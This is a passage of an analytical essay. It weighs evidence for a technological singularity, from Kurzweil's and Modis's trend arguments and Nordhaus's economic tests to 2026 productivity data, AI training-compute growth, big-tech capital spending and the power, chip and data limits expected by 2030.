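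*Superexponential Long-Term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) provides the best statistical support for Kurzweil. The researchers took six long series on the storage, transmission and processing of information, five of which go back to the nineteenth century, and tested whether doubling times had stayed constant. They could reject a plain exponential in all six cases, but could not reject growth with shrinking doubling times. Kurzweil was therefore right about the past of information technology, at least over a century or more. But the finding covers only information technology, and the data came from a collection published in 2006, so they include hardly any of the period after clock speeds stalled. Nagy and colleagues also questioned whether such trends could last.

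The acceleration in computing per dollar did not last. The formula Kurzweil fitted to the twentieth century implies a doubling time of 1.2 years in 2000 and 0.9 years in 2023. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (2022), in *Trends in GPU Price-Performance*, examined 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found a doubling time of about 2.5 years. Much of the gap is probably because Kurzweil's yearly doubling depended on chips becoming both denser and faster, and after 2004 they only became denser.

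Kurzweil's best-known hardware forecast was that $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain, which he put at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, around 2023. The leading consumer graphics card of that year cost $1,600. Per $1,000, it delivered about 5 × 10^13 calculations per second in standard arithmetic and 4 × 10^14 in the coarser arithmetic that AI often uses. The forecast was therefore 50 to 400 times too high, which amounts to 14 to 22 years of progress at the measured pace. But nobody knows how much computing a brain does. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, gave a range of 10^14 to 10^16, and at the bottom of that range the forecast was about right. Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* fairly concludes that Kurzweil is better overall at predicting a technology's direction than its pace, since few trends keep the same pace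 for twenty years.

### Ceilings that proved too low

Modis held that exponentials turn into S-curves, and in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) he applied this view to Kurzweil's double exponential. He argued that the double exponential came from dividing one logistic curve (processor performance) by another (processor cost), and that such a ratio need not keep accelerating. Later prices have supported him on that point.

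Modis estimated how much growth remained in three cases by fitting or assuming a ceiling for each, and all three ceilings have held up badly. He put the ceiling for world population at 9 billion, but the United Nations now expects a peak of 10.3 billion. He wrote that American oil production followed a logistic curve extremely closely, which implied that annual output would keep falling. Instead, it more than doubled in the decade after 2008, when companies learned to extract oil from shale. For Moore's law, he allowed a further gain of about 30 times, but each half of the B200 has about 60 times as many transistors as the largest processor of 2006, which had 1.7 billion.

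Oil is the most instructive of these failures because the logistic curve described the old method of extraction well but did not predict that companies would find another. This supports Kurzweil's account of successive S-curves, though one case cannot show that a replacement will always arrive on time.

### The milestone charts

Kurzweil's claim about technology as a whole is bolder than his claim about computers. He holds that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, and that the twenty-first century will therefore see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Ten years at twice that rate, ten at four times and so on up to 1,024 times add up to 20,460 years. But there is no unit for a "year of progress", so Kurzweil instead used lists of milestones, from the origin of life to the personal computer.

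Ray Kurzweil's chart "Countdown to Singularity" plots how long ago each milestone happened against the time until the next one, with both axes logarithmic. The points fall close to a straight line. Ten thousand years ago, major inventions came several thousand years apart, and a century ago they came a few decades apart. In *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005), the blogger Kevin Drum noticed that the line stopped about thirty years before the present. He extended it to the previous month and found that major inventions should have been arriving about a week apart.

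The absurd result follows from the chart's geometry. On the line, the gap to the next milestone is roughly a quarter of the time left until the chart's zero point, which is just the date its maker counts back from. Gaps that shrink this way are hyperbolic, like von Foerster's doublings, and infinitely many fit in before zero.

The writer Kevin Kelly turned this into a general objection in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium. He argued that someone who drew the chart in 1800 would have found a singularity in 1800, and every later generation would have found one in its own time. Kurzweil replied that the line on such a chart can't be extended into the future, because the logarithmic axis covers only time before the present. He said the chart's only purpose was to show that change had accelerated. The reply is correct, but it means the chart can't be used to date the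 singularity, so Kurzweil's dates have to come from computing trends.

Kelly's argument is clearly right for an exponential, which looks the same from every point. The milestone chart is different, because the same list of events cannot form a straight line when measured back from both 1800 and 2005. For his argument to apply to the chart, someone in 1800 would have to include recent events that seemed important then but that later compilers dropped. This is quite likely, since people remember the recent past in more detail. But a compiler who picks equally many events from the last ten years, the last hundred and the last thousand will get a straight line even if the true rate of change never varied, so the chart cannot distinguish accelerating change from people's weaker memory of the distant past.

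The lists themselves are also weak. Kurzweil took the data from two articles by Modis, who knew its flaws. Modis had collected fourteen lists, but only Carl Sagan's covered the whole history of the universe with dates. Modis had added the dates to another list himself, filled a third with his own guesses, and taken some data from a biology professor's assignment posted online. Kurzweil added the average of thirteen of the lists as another list and counted fifteen independent sources.

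Modis nevertheless made his own forecasts from 28 milestones, ending in 1995 with the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome. He assumed that all the milestones were equally important, and that a milestone's importance equals the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. Under these assumptions, a shorter gap between milestones means a larger gain in complexity, and any curve fitted to complexity gives dates for future milestones. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) shows that the two candidate curves fit the past about equally well, except at the latest point, but diverge immediately afterwards.

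| Milestone after 1995 | Exponential fit | Logistic fit |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 |
| Fifth | 2021 | 2515 |

Modis wrote that none of the five milestones predicted by the exponential forecast had appeared. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) later counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the Internet, ten years earlier than his logistic forecast. One milestone in 28 years is still far closer to the logistic forecast than to the exponential one. Modis has since refitted the curve to fourteen milestones of human history and expects the next one around 2050 to 2052.

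This is a real test, which most milestone arguments don't offer, but Modis has a stake in the result and also judges it. Someone else might have counted the smartphone or gene editing as milestones. His new data also include 25 events that ChatGPT suggested and he edited. He cites an R² of 0.985 to support the new fit, although he had rightly criticised Kurzweil for treating R² as a mark of quality.

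### Innovation per head and the complexity brake

The physicist Jonathan Huebner reached the opposite conclusion from a longer list than Kurzweil's. In 2005 he divided some 7,000 important innovations by world population, and American patents by the population of the United States. Innovation had peaked in 1873 by one measure and in 1916 by the other, according to Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*. Kurzweil told *New Scientist* that Huebner's list was arbitrary and had no basis as a measure of innovation. That criticism is reasonable, but it applies equally to the lists behind Kurzweil's own charts.

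A bigger problem is that Huebner divides the number of innovations by population. The world had more than four times as many people in 2005 as in 1873, so innovations per person could have halved while the total per year more than doubled. The speed of technological change depends on the total. The decline Huebner found is therefore compatible with steady or even accelerating progress, just as falling research productivity was compatible with Moore's law.

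Patent counts are also a weak measure of progress because, as the AI researcher François Chollet argues in *The Singularity is not coming*, they reflect how many people work in a field rather than how fast it advances. In his view, science has progressed linearly even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially. Transistor counts are a clear exception, but for most of science, whether progress has been linear depends on what one counts as a step forward.

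In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves proposed a reason for such a slowdown, which they called the complexity brake. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more elaborate theories to progress further. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out how they applied this to AI. They argued that human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware, and that there are three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. They thought a detailed understanding of the brain was unlikely by 2045.

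Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, complained that Allen had cited only his 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in his later book. One of those arguments is that the brain's design must be fairly simple, because the genome that contains it compresses to between 30 and 100 million bytes. The genome's size limits the length of the instructions, but short instructions can build something very hard to understand. The estimate also leaves out the living cell that a genome needs to work and the years of experience that a brain needs.

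AI developers eventually took the third way. They built the language models of the 2020s by training large neural networks on text and other data, without a detailed theory of the brain. Allen and Greaves may have been right about neuroscience, but its progress has turned out to be a poor guide to progress in AI.

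## Productivity statistics and Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Kurzweil and Modis argued about how fast technology improves. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist, asked whether faster computers were speeding up the whole economy. By his figures, the amount of computing a dollar buys grew by about 53% a year from 1940 to 2014. Yet American productivity was growing more slowly at the end of that period than in the 1950s. Nordhaus worked out what would have to change before computing could speed up growth in the rest of the economy, and which official statistics could be used to detect it.

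### How cheap computing could speed up growth

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) observed that an economy does not run on information alone, because people need food and houses, which take labour, energy and materials to make. He simplified the problem to a single product made from labour and information capital, such as computers and software. In this model, the workforce grows slowly or not at all, while information capital becomes more productive at a steady rate.

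What happens next depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. Suppose the cost of computing falls by 1% relative to wages. If firms respond by using 1.25% more computing per worker, σ is 1.25, and they end up spending more on computing relative to wages even though each unit is cheaper. If σ is below 1, they buy only a little more and its share of spending shrinks. In symbols,

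capital income / labour income = m·(A·K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

where K is the amount of information capital, A its productivity, L the number of workers and m a constant. A·K/L is effective capital per worker.

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) is 1.25 and effective capital per worker grows by 10% a year, the return on capital falls relative to wages by 10%/1.25, or 8% a year. The ratio of capital income to labour income therefore rises by 2% a year. If capital starts with a third of all income, this ratio is 0.5, and it must quadruple to 2 before capital receives two thirds. At 2% a year, that takes about 70 years.

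Output per worker grows at capital's share times 10%, so the same improvement in computers has very different effects at different elasticities.

| Elasticity | Capital's share at the start | Capital's share after 70 years | Growth at the start | Growth after 70 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 33% | 67% | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 0.8 | 33% | 8% | 3.3% | 0.8% |

Nordhaus's own simulation is more dramatic. It also has an elasticity of 1.25, and technology makes capital 10% more productive each year. But people invest a fixed share of the growing output in more information capital, so effective capital grows by more than 10% a year, and its growth rate keeps rising. Economic growth exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. Wages are rising by 200% a year in year 80, although by then workers receive only a tiny share of total income.

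Once almost all income goes to capital, the growth rate of output approaches

g = h + s·A

where h is the yearly improvement in capital's productivity, s is the share of output that people invest, and A is scaled so that output equals A·K. Because A grows exponentially, output is a double exponential, like Kurzweil's curve for computing. With no date of infinity to look for, Nordhaus chose a threshold instead and counted the singularity as having arrived when growth passes 20% a year.

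### The tests and their results

Nordhaus circulated the paper in 2015, revised it in 2017 and published it in 2021. Each version has six tests, but after 2015 he replaced the tests of capital-goods prices and wages with a test of the elasticity itself and a check on measurement errors. The verdicts below on the two dropped tests come from the summary in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, and the rest come from the 2017 version.

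| Test | Prediction for an approaching singularity | US data | Verdict | Versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Rises | Productivity by decade, 1890–2014 | Fails | All |
| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100% | National accounts, 1948–2015 | Passes, about a century away | All |
| Capital relative to output | Rises ever faster | Private capital since 1960 | Fails | All |
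| Information capital's share of all capital | Rises towards 100% | Private fixed assets since 1960 | Passes, over a century away | All |
| Prices of capital goods | Fall fast | Prices of equipment and other capital | Fails outside computers | 2015 |
| Wage growth | Accelerates | Wages | Fails | 2015 |
| Elasticity of substitution | Above 1 | Earlier studies, and business data for 1948–2014 | Ambiguous | 2017, 2021 |
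| Hidden productivity growth | Appears in industries that use computers | Productivity by industry, 1987–2014 | Fails | 2017, 2021 |

The productivity test uses growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. This growth was fastest in the 1950s and averaged only 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014.

The model depends most on the elasticity of substitution, which economists know poorly. Published estimates for capital and labour range from about 0.7 to 1.25. Nordhaus's estimate for 1948–2014 was 1.08 if he assumed that technology favoured neither input, and 0.66 if he let it drift steadily in favour of one of them. A rising capital share can come from easy substitution or from such a drift, and the data cannot separate the two. Even with an elasticity of 1.08, the 70 years in the worked example become almost 190. For information capital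 alone, Nordhaus found elasticities above 1 over the period since 1929, but only 0.71 for information-processing equipment after 2000.

Capital's share of income had been rising by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000. In the simulation, growth passes 20% when that share passes 80%, which a straight-line projection put around 2100, give or take twenty years. That date offers limited reassurance, because in the worked example capital's share rises by 4.6 points in the first decade, almost exactly the pace Nordhaus measured. By this statistic alone, the United States looked like an economy in the early decades of an approach to singularity, but its productivity was growing far too slowly to fit the model.

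Nordhaus checked for measurement errors in reply to Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, who argued that official statistics miss much of what Silicon Valley produces. Nordhaus reasoned that if the statistics understated how good computers had become, productivity in the industries that use them would seem to rise without explanation. For example, an airline with better software than the statistics recorded would carry more passengers with what looked like the same inputs. He found no broad acceleration in such unexplained gains.

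That check cannot cover what consumers buy directly, so he estimated the possible error from those purchases separately. Consumer purchases of information technology were about 2.5% of GDP, and he assumed that statisticians might understate their productivity growth by as much as 10% a year. The 2017 version gives the resulting error in total productivity growth as 0.025% a year, but 2.5% times 10% is 0.25%, ten times as much. The corrected figure is still too small to hide an explosion, but it isn't negligible when measured total productivity growth is about 1% a year.

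Nordhaus (2021) tentatively concluded that a singularity is not near, and claimed that the tests could give early warning of one.

### What the tests could miss

The economist Robin Hanson took the results as a failure of the model. In *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he noted that four of the six predictions had the wrong sign and that the best estimates put the elasticity below 1, where no acceleration occurs. But he added that many other economic models of a singularity were possible. He thought this one set a good standard for others, and asked whether anyone could find a simple, concrete model that fitted the data better. The tests are evidence against a gradual takeover by ever-cheaper computers, but are much less relevant to other routes, such as the loop of machine researchers that Scott Alexander described.

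One participant in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion objected that Nordhaus used a fairly small amount of short-term data and a model with strong assumptions about technological change. The choice of period matters because, as Davidson (2021) points out in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years. Nordhaus's data fall entirely within that steady period and leave out the long acceleration that Roodman modelled. Still, the same participant put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below one half, based on this sort of economic evidence.

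Failing the test of capital relative to output is only weak evidence against a singularity, because the ratio may move in the opposite direction from the one Nordhaus expected. He expected it to rise, with capital measured in quality-adjusted units. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) drops the test because machines that run an economy by themselves would each produce more and more, so the ratio would eventually fall. The formula above gives the same result if capital is counted in unadjusted units, since output is then A·K and A keeps growing.

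Past estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor may be a poor guide to AI systems that can write software. They reflect how easily firms could replace workers with the machines available at the time. A machine that can do a wider range of jobs changes the elasticity itself, and Nordhaus saw no reason for it to stay constant.

The tests can also be slow, because a technology affects economic statistics only after firms have bought it, learned to use it and sold something as a result. The statistics are also noisy. If annual productivity growth varies by about one percentage point around its average, an observer needs some eight years to be reasonably sure that the average has risen by 0.7 points. A jump to 10% would be obvious within a year, so the tests are slow mainly to detect a modest acceleration. They also give less warning when the technology advances faster.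 If effective capital per worker grew by 50% a year in the worked example instead of 10%, capital's share would rise from one third to two thirds in 14 years, leaving little time to act on Nordhaus's early warning.

### The figures up to 2026

American productivity growth has picked up since Nordhaus wrote. Output per hour in businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) figures in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.2% a year, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. Workers now produce nearly 5% more per hour than they would have if the earlier rate had continued. Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026) gives revised BLS growth rates of 3.2% for 2024 and 2.3% for 2025.

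The recent improvement in productivity growth is real but not unusual. Productivity grew by close to 3% a year between 1995 and 2004, when firms adopted the Internet, and then slowed again. The current average starts before the pandemic, three years before ChatGPT was released, so AI cannot account for all of the improvement.

The quarterly figures in headlines are much less informative. The 3.6% in The Tribune's title is one quarter's growth expressed as a yearly rate. BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reported 4.9% on that basis for the third quarter of 2025, when productivity was only 1.9% higher than a year earlier. For the second quarter of 2026, BLS first estimated 1.4% and revised it to 2.1% three months later.

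Labour's share of output has moved more clearly in the direction Nordhaus predicted. It fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The previous record low that BLS reported was 53.8%, for the last quarter of 2025. If capital's share is everything that workers don't receive, it is now 47%. It would reach 80% around 2097 at the pace Nordhaus measured, but in the late 2050s at the pace of the latest three quarters. That difference of about forty years depends on a fall of 0.8 points, some of which may come from revisions to the data. A falling labour share also doesn't prove that machines are replacing people, because non-labour income includes depreciation and rents, and firms with little competition can raise their profits without automating anything.

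US wages still do not meet Nordhaus's 2015 test for a singularity. In his worked example, wage growth starts at 2.7% a year and then accelerates. US hourly pay rose by 1.0% after inflation in the year to the third quarter of 2026. In Nordhaus's model, labour's share of income shrinks while wages boom, but so far the United States has seen only the shrinking share.

Information capital looks stronger than it did in 2017. Information-processing equipment has regained the share of business equipment it last had in the early 2000s, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, and software and research make up a growing share of business assets. Some of the equipment is going into AI data centres. The price test is less favourable. Nordhaus had found prices falling fast for only one kind of capital, computers. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found that the performance per dollar of graphics processors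 doubled every 2.5 years up to 2021. This is a gain of 32% a year, well below Nordhaus's long-run figure of 53%.

The Stanford tracker keeps three of Nordhaus's tests and adds others, such as interest rates and electricity generation, for a total of twelve indicators. Interest rates should rise before an explosion because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save. In July 2026, six indicators were neutral, four were mild evidence of a transformation, two were strong evidence and none counted against it. The researchers still saw no decisive evidence.

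Their caution is right, because their method can rate an indicator as strong evidence when it merely continues an old upward trend. They estimate how each indicator varied up to 2019, centre that range on its level in 2010, and count a recent value as strong evidence if it is at or above the 95th percentile. Both of the "strong" indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, were continuing old upward trends. The measures of growth in output, labour productivity and total factor productivity were all neutral.

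### Weak gains or late gains

Economists disagree about how to interpret the modest productivity figures. Robert Gordon argued in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that electricity, engines and clean water transformed nearly every part of life between 1870 and 1970, and that computers have changed a narrower range of activities. On this view, the surge in productivity growth that ended in 2004 accounted for most of the gains computers could provide.

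Daron Acemoglu made a similar case for AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect within ten years by the average cost saving on each. He estimated that about 20% of tasks were exposed to AI and that firms could profitably automate 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. With an average saving of about 14%, total factor productivity would rise by about 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07% a year. The method is sound for small improvements to existing work. But the inputs came from experiments with early language models, and the calculation leaves out new products and faster science, where an explosion would have to begin.

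Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson (2021) offered the other reading in *The Productivity J-Curve*. A new general-purpose technology requires firms to retrain people and redesign their work, and statisticians count the cost of this effort but not most of what it creates. For example, if a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a day and assigns five of them to rebuild its systems, output drops to 95 and measured productivity falls by 5%. When the five return to production and all 100 workers make 1.1 units each, output rises to 110. Measured productivity has then risen by 16% from its low, though the true gain is 10%. Plotted over time, the figures dip and then rise, like a J.

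Unrecorded improvements in computers raise the measured productivity of the industries that use them, while unrecorded reorganisation lowers it. If both happened at once, the effects could cancel out, and Nordhaus's test for hidden productivity growth would find nothing.

Evidence from firms gives the delay theory some support. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (Kristina McElheran and colleagues, 2025) used census data on American manufacturers and found that productivity fell by 1.3 percentage points after firms adopted AI. The estimated loss was far larger after correcting for which firms chose to adopt, and older firms lost the most. Early adopters later grew faster than their peers. However, the data end in 2021, so they mostly cover systems for prediction and quality control. Firms may find chatbots easier to adopt than systems that require reorganising a factory.

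In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 7,000 workplaces to official records. Chatbot users saved about 3% of their working time on average, but neither their earnings nor their hours changed detectably. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, yet more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The firms expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, which would be only about half a percentage point a year, though roughly seven times Acemoglu's yearly figure.

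Both readings fit these results, since a firm that has gained nothing yet may be reorganising or may have little to gain. Historical precedents support the delay theory. Factories took decades to exploit electric motors, and economists looked in vain for the effect of computers for years before productivity surged in the late 1990s. The delay theory is also harder to refute than the other reading, because a supporter can always say the gains need more time. If it is right, early adopters should at least pull ahead soon. But a J-curve only describes delayed gains from a single technology. After 1995, productivity grew faster for about ten years and then slowed to its old rate, so a delayed boom would not by itself be the start of an economic singularity.

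### Why slow sectors hold growth back

The economist William Baumol noticed in the 1960s that a string quartet needs as many musicians as it did in Mozart's time. As other industries become more productive, wages rise everywhere, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people still want concerts and similar services, the sectors with slow productivity growth take up a growing share of total spending and lower average growth.

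Suppose a product takes ten hours to make, five of information work and five of hands-on work, and neither can replace the other. Computers then make the information work faster by 10% a year, compounded continuously, while the hands-on work stays as it is. After ten years, the product takes 6.8 hours. After thirty it takes 5.2, and it can never take less than five. Output per worker is

2 / (1 + e^(−0.1·t))

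times its starting level after t years. Growth starts at 5% a year, slows to 2.7% after ten years and is below 0.5% after thirty. The formula is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 2, starting at its inflection point. So an input that improves exponentially forever produces an output that levels off, with no slowdown in the technology at all.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2017) built this effect into a model of automation in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. When machines take over a task, output rises, but the task's price and its share of spending fall. American farms, for example, became vastly more productive and shrank to about 1% of the economy. Automation can therefore continue for a long time with steady growth and a fairly stable capital share.

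The size of the drag in practice is less clear. Nordhaus tested for it in 89 categories of American consumer spending since 1929 and found that the goods whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending. This shift slowed consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. Computers instead gained share, rising from 2.0% to about 2.6% of spending in the decade after 2000, as an elasticity of 1.25 would predict. Because they started from such a small base, this added only 0.06 percentage points to consumption growth.

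The ceiling in the example holds only while the hands-on work stays slow. If machines can do half of it, the ceiling doubles, and if the remaining human hours shrink by 2% a year, the ceiling rises by 2% a year. It disappears only when no essential task needs a person. Until then, long-run growth depends on how quickly machines take over the hardest tasks, and very little on how much they improve at tasks they already do well.

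Charles Jones calls the slow tasks weak links, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), he and Christopher Tonetti fitted a model of this kind to American history and let machines gradually automate both production and research. In the model, growth accelerates over the next 75 years, but very slowly. Output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would be without the acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060. However, they calibrated the pace of automation on the past. The record of earlier automation cannot rule out an AI system that could take over most of the remaining tasks within a few years, which would remove the limits set by weak links much sooner.

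*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger et al., 2026) asked economists, AI specialists, forecasters with strong records and members of the public to forecast the American economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at many mental and physical tasks by 2030. The economists expected faster growth in that scenario than in the others, but their median forecast stayed in the low single digits in all three, far below Nordhaus's 20%. Since the rapid scenario assumes the AI progress, such low forecasts must reflect what economists believe about the economy, such as slow adoption and weak links. Those beliefs are based on technologies that left a great deal of work for people to do, so they are least reliable in the rapid scenario.

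## AI training compute and the spending that pays for it

AI shows up in productivity statistics only after firms have bought it and learned to use it. It shows up in spending earlier, because developers have to pay for computing power before they have a model to sell. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, has grown far faster than Moore's law, and most of that growth comes from increased spending.

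### Five times a year

The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026) that the training compute of the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four- to sixfold. At the fivefold rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months, compared with every two years for transistor counts.

Data on the newest models are scarce. The largest training run with a public estimate is still Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 after about 5 × 10^26 operations. Most developers of closed models no longer publish such figures, and Epoch AI acknowledges in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that it has little data on them after early 2025. Fivefold growth is therefore largely an extrapolation for the models of 2026, though indirect evidence supports a similar rate. OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023,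 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Allowing for more efficient chips, Epoch AI estimates that the company's computing power roughly quadrupled each year.

The compute in a training run is a product of three things:

compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × length of training

Epoch AI estimates that the length of training runs has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Nvidia's B200 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as the H100 of two years earlier, which is growth of about 1.5-fold a year. For training compute to grow fivefold a year, the number of chips must then have risen about 2.4-fold a year, making it the largest contributor of the three. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives the same ranking for the period since 2018.

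Training compute grows through both larger budgets and cheaper computing. The cost of training runs has grown by a factor of 3.5 each year, and since 2023 the chip performance a dollar buys has grown by a factor of 1.49 each year. Together, these rates imply that training compute grows by a factor of about 5.2 each year, with rising budgets accounting for about three quarters of that growth on a logarithmic scale. As with Moore's law, much of the exponential growth in the technology comes from exponential growth in spending.

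Training runs cannot keep getting longer, because chips and methods improve so fast that a run of more than about nine months would do worse than a shorter one started later. Epoch AI expects the largest runs to reach that length around 2027, give or take two years. Training compute would then grow about 3.6 times a year instead of 5, unless developers add chips faster.

### Why steady progress needs exponential inputs

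Developers buy more compute because it improves models in a predictable way. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained models of many sizes and measured each one's loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next piece of a text. Loss fell along a smooth curve as compute rose. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind refined the result in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). If a developer divides compute well between a bigger model and more data, their fit is roughly

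loss = 1.7 + k·C^(−0.15)

where C is training compute and k is a constant. No amount of compute removes the 1.7, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

Ten times as much compute shrinks the second term by about 30%. A hundred times as much halves it, and a thousand times as much cuts it to about 35% of its original size. Each further cut of about 30% requires ten times as much compute as the one before. A developer whose compute grows fivefold a year achieves such a cut every 17 months. If compute only doubles each year, each cut takes 40 months, and if every run is the same size, scaling brings no further cuts.

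Loss does not directly measure usefulness. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which the best models have gained a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. As with Felten's chess ratings, exponential growth in inputs has produced linear growth on a scale whose units are partly a matter of choice. Each further step costs the companies a constant multiple of the previous one, so what matters to them is whether customers will also pay a constant multiple more for each step.

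### When the spending has to slow

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta pay for much of the world's AI hardware. After first-quarter results, the *Financial Times* put their planned capital spending for 2026 at about $725 billion, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025. The plans have changed little since. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the firms' combined October guidance at $720 billion to $740 billion, and finds that their third-quarter spending was 84% higher than a year earlier.

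The table projects spending forward at 77% growth a year and compares it with US GDP, which is about $32 trillion in 2026. It assumes that GDP grows by 5% a year before adjusting for inflation.

| Year | Spending of the four firms ($ trillion) | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.7 | 2% |
| 2027 | 1.3 | 4% |
| 2028 | 2.3 | 6% |
| 2029 | 4.0 | 11% |
| 2030 | 7.1 | 18% |
| 2032 | 22 | 52% |
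| 2034 | 70 | 148% |

At its present growth rate, spending would pass today's US GDP after 6.6 years and overtake a growing GDP after 7.3. It would have to slow well before then. By 2030, four companies would be investing 18% of GDP, about the share that all American businesses and home buyers together invest now. GDP is only a point of comparison here, because the companies also build abroad. Slower growth would mostly delay the problem, since spending that grew 40% a year would reach 18% of GDP in 2033. Growth near the present rate can continue into the 2030s only if AI makes the economy grow much faster.

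Forecasts for 2027 already show some slowing in spending growth. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports a Bank of America estimate of up to $1,163 billion for that year. If the estimate covers the same firms, growth would fall to about 60%.

The leading AI developers can outgrow the industry for a while by taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, a 20% share becomes 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as total production. Even with chips improving by 49% a year, fourfold growth would then require 2.7 times as much spending each year. An industry that spent $1 trillion in 2027 would have to spend $7.2 trillion in 2029.

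### Power, chips and data by 2030

Physical limits could slow the trend even if funding continued. The most detailed estimates are in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, which Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI published in August 2024. They estimated the largest training run each limit would allow in 2030. The last two columns below compare their central estimates with Grok 4 and extend fivefold growth from its release.

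| Limit | Range (operations) | Central estimate | Multiple of Grok 4 | Date at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 2 × 10^29 | 400 | Spring 2029 |
| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 9 × 10^29 | 1,800 | Early 2030 |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 2 × 10^30 | 4,000 | Late 2030 |
| Delays in moving data between chips | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | 3 × 10^31 | 60,000 | 2032 |

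Epoch AI still wrote in November 2026 that the trends appear set to continue through 2030. By this arithmetic, that is a little optimistic for fivefold growth, which would reach the central estimate for power more than a year before the end of 2030. But the ranges are wide, and at the top of the power range the trend could last until late 2030.

Power is the tightest limit because sites take years to build. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years. *Russell's Teapot* (Storm 2026), a working paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, cites estimates that builders have started only a third of the American data centres they have announced, and that about half of those due in 2026 will be delayed or cancelled. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late, according to Fitzgerald. Yet the computing power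 of the AI chips sold each quarter is still growing 2.5-fold a year. Chip sales are a better measure of growth than cancelled projects, because announcements were always a poor guide to construction.

Larger investments in compute take longer to carry out. Epoch AI estimates that a developer investing up to $1 billion can buy the chips within about half a year. An investment of $10 billion to $30 billion requires a very large data centre or power plant, which takes two to three years to build. An investment of $300 billion requires a new chip factory, which takes four to five years. Companies must therefore commit to the largest expansions years before they know what customers will pay.

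The data limit is the least certain. *Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimates that there are about 300 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, of public human-written text, and that developers will have used all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032. By Hoffmann's rule of about 20 tokens for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model), that much text is the right amount for a training run of about 3 × 10^28 operations. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, runs will reach that size around the beginning of 2028. Developers can go further by repeating text, adding images and video, or training models on problems with checkable answers, but nobody knows how much further these methods will take them.

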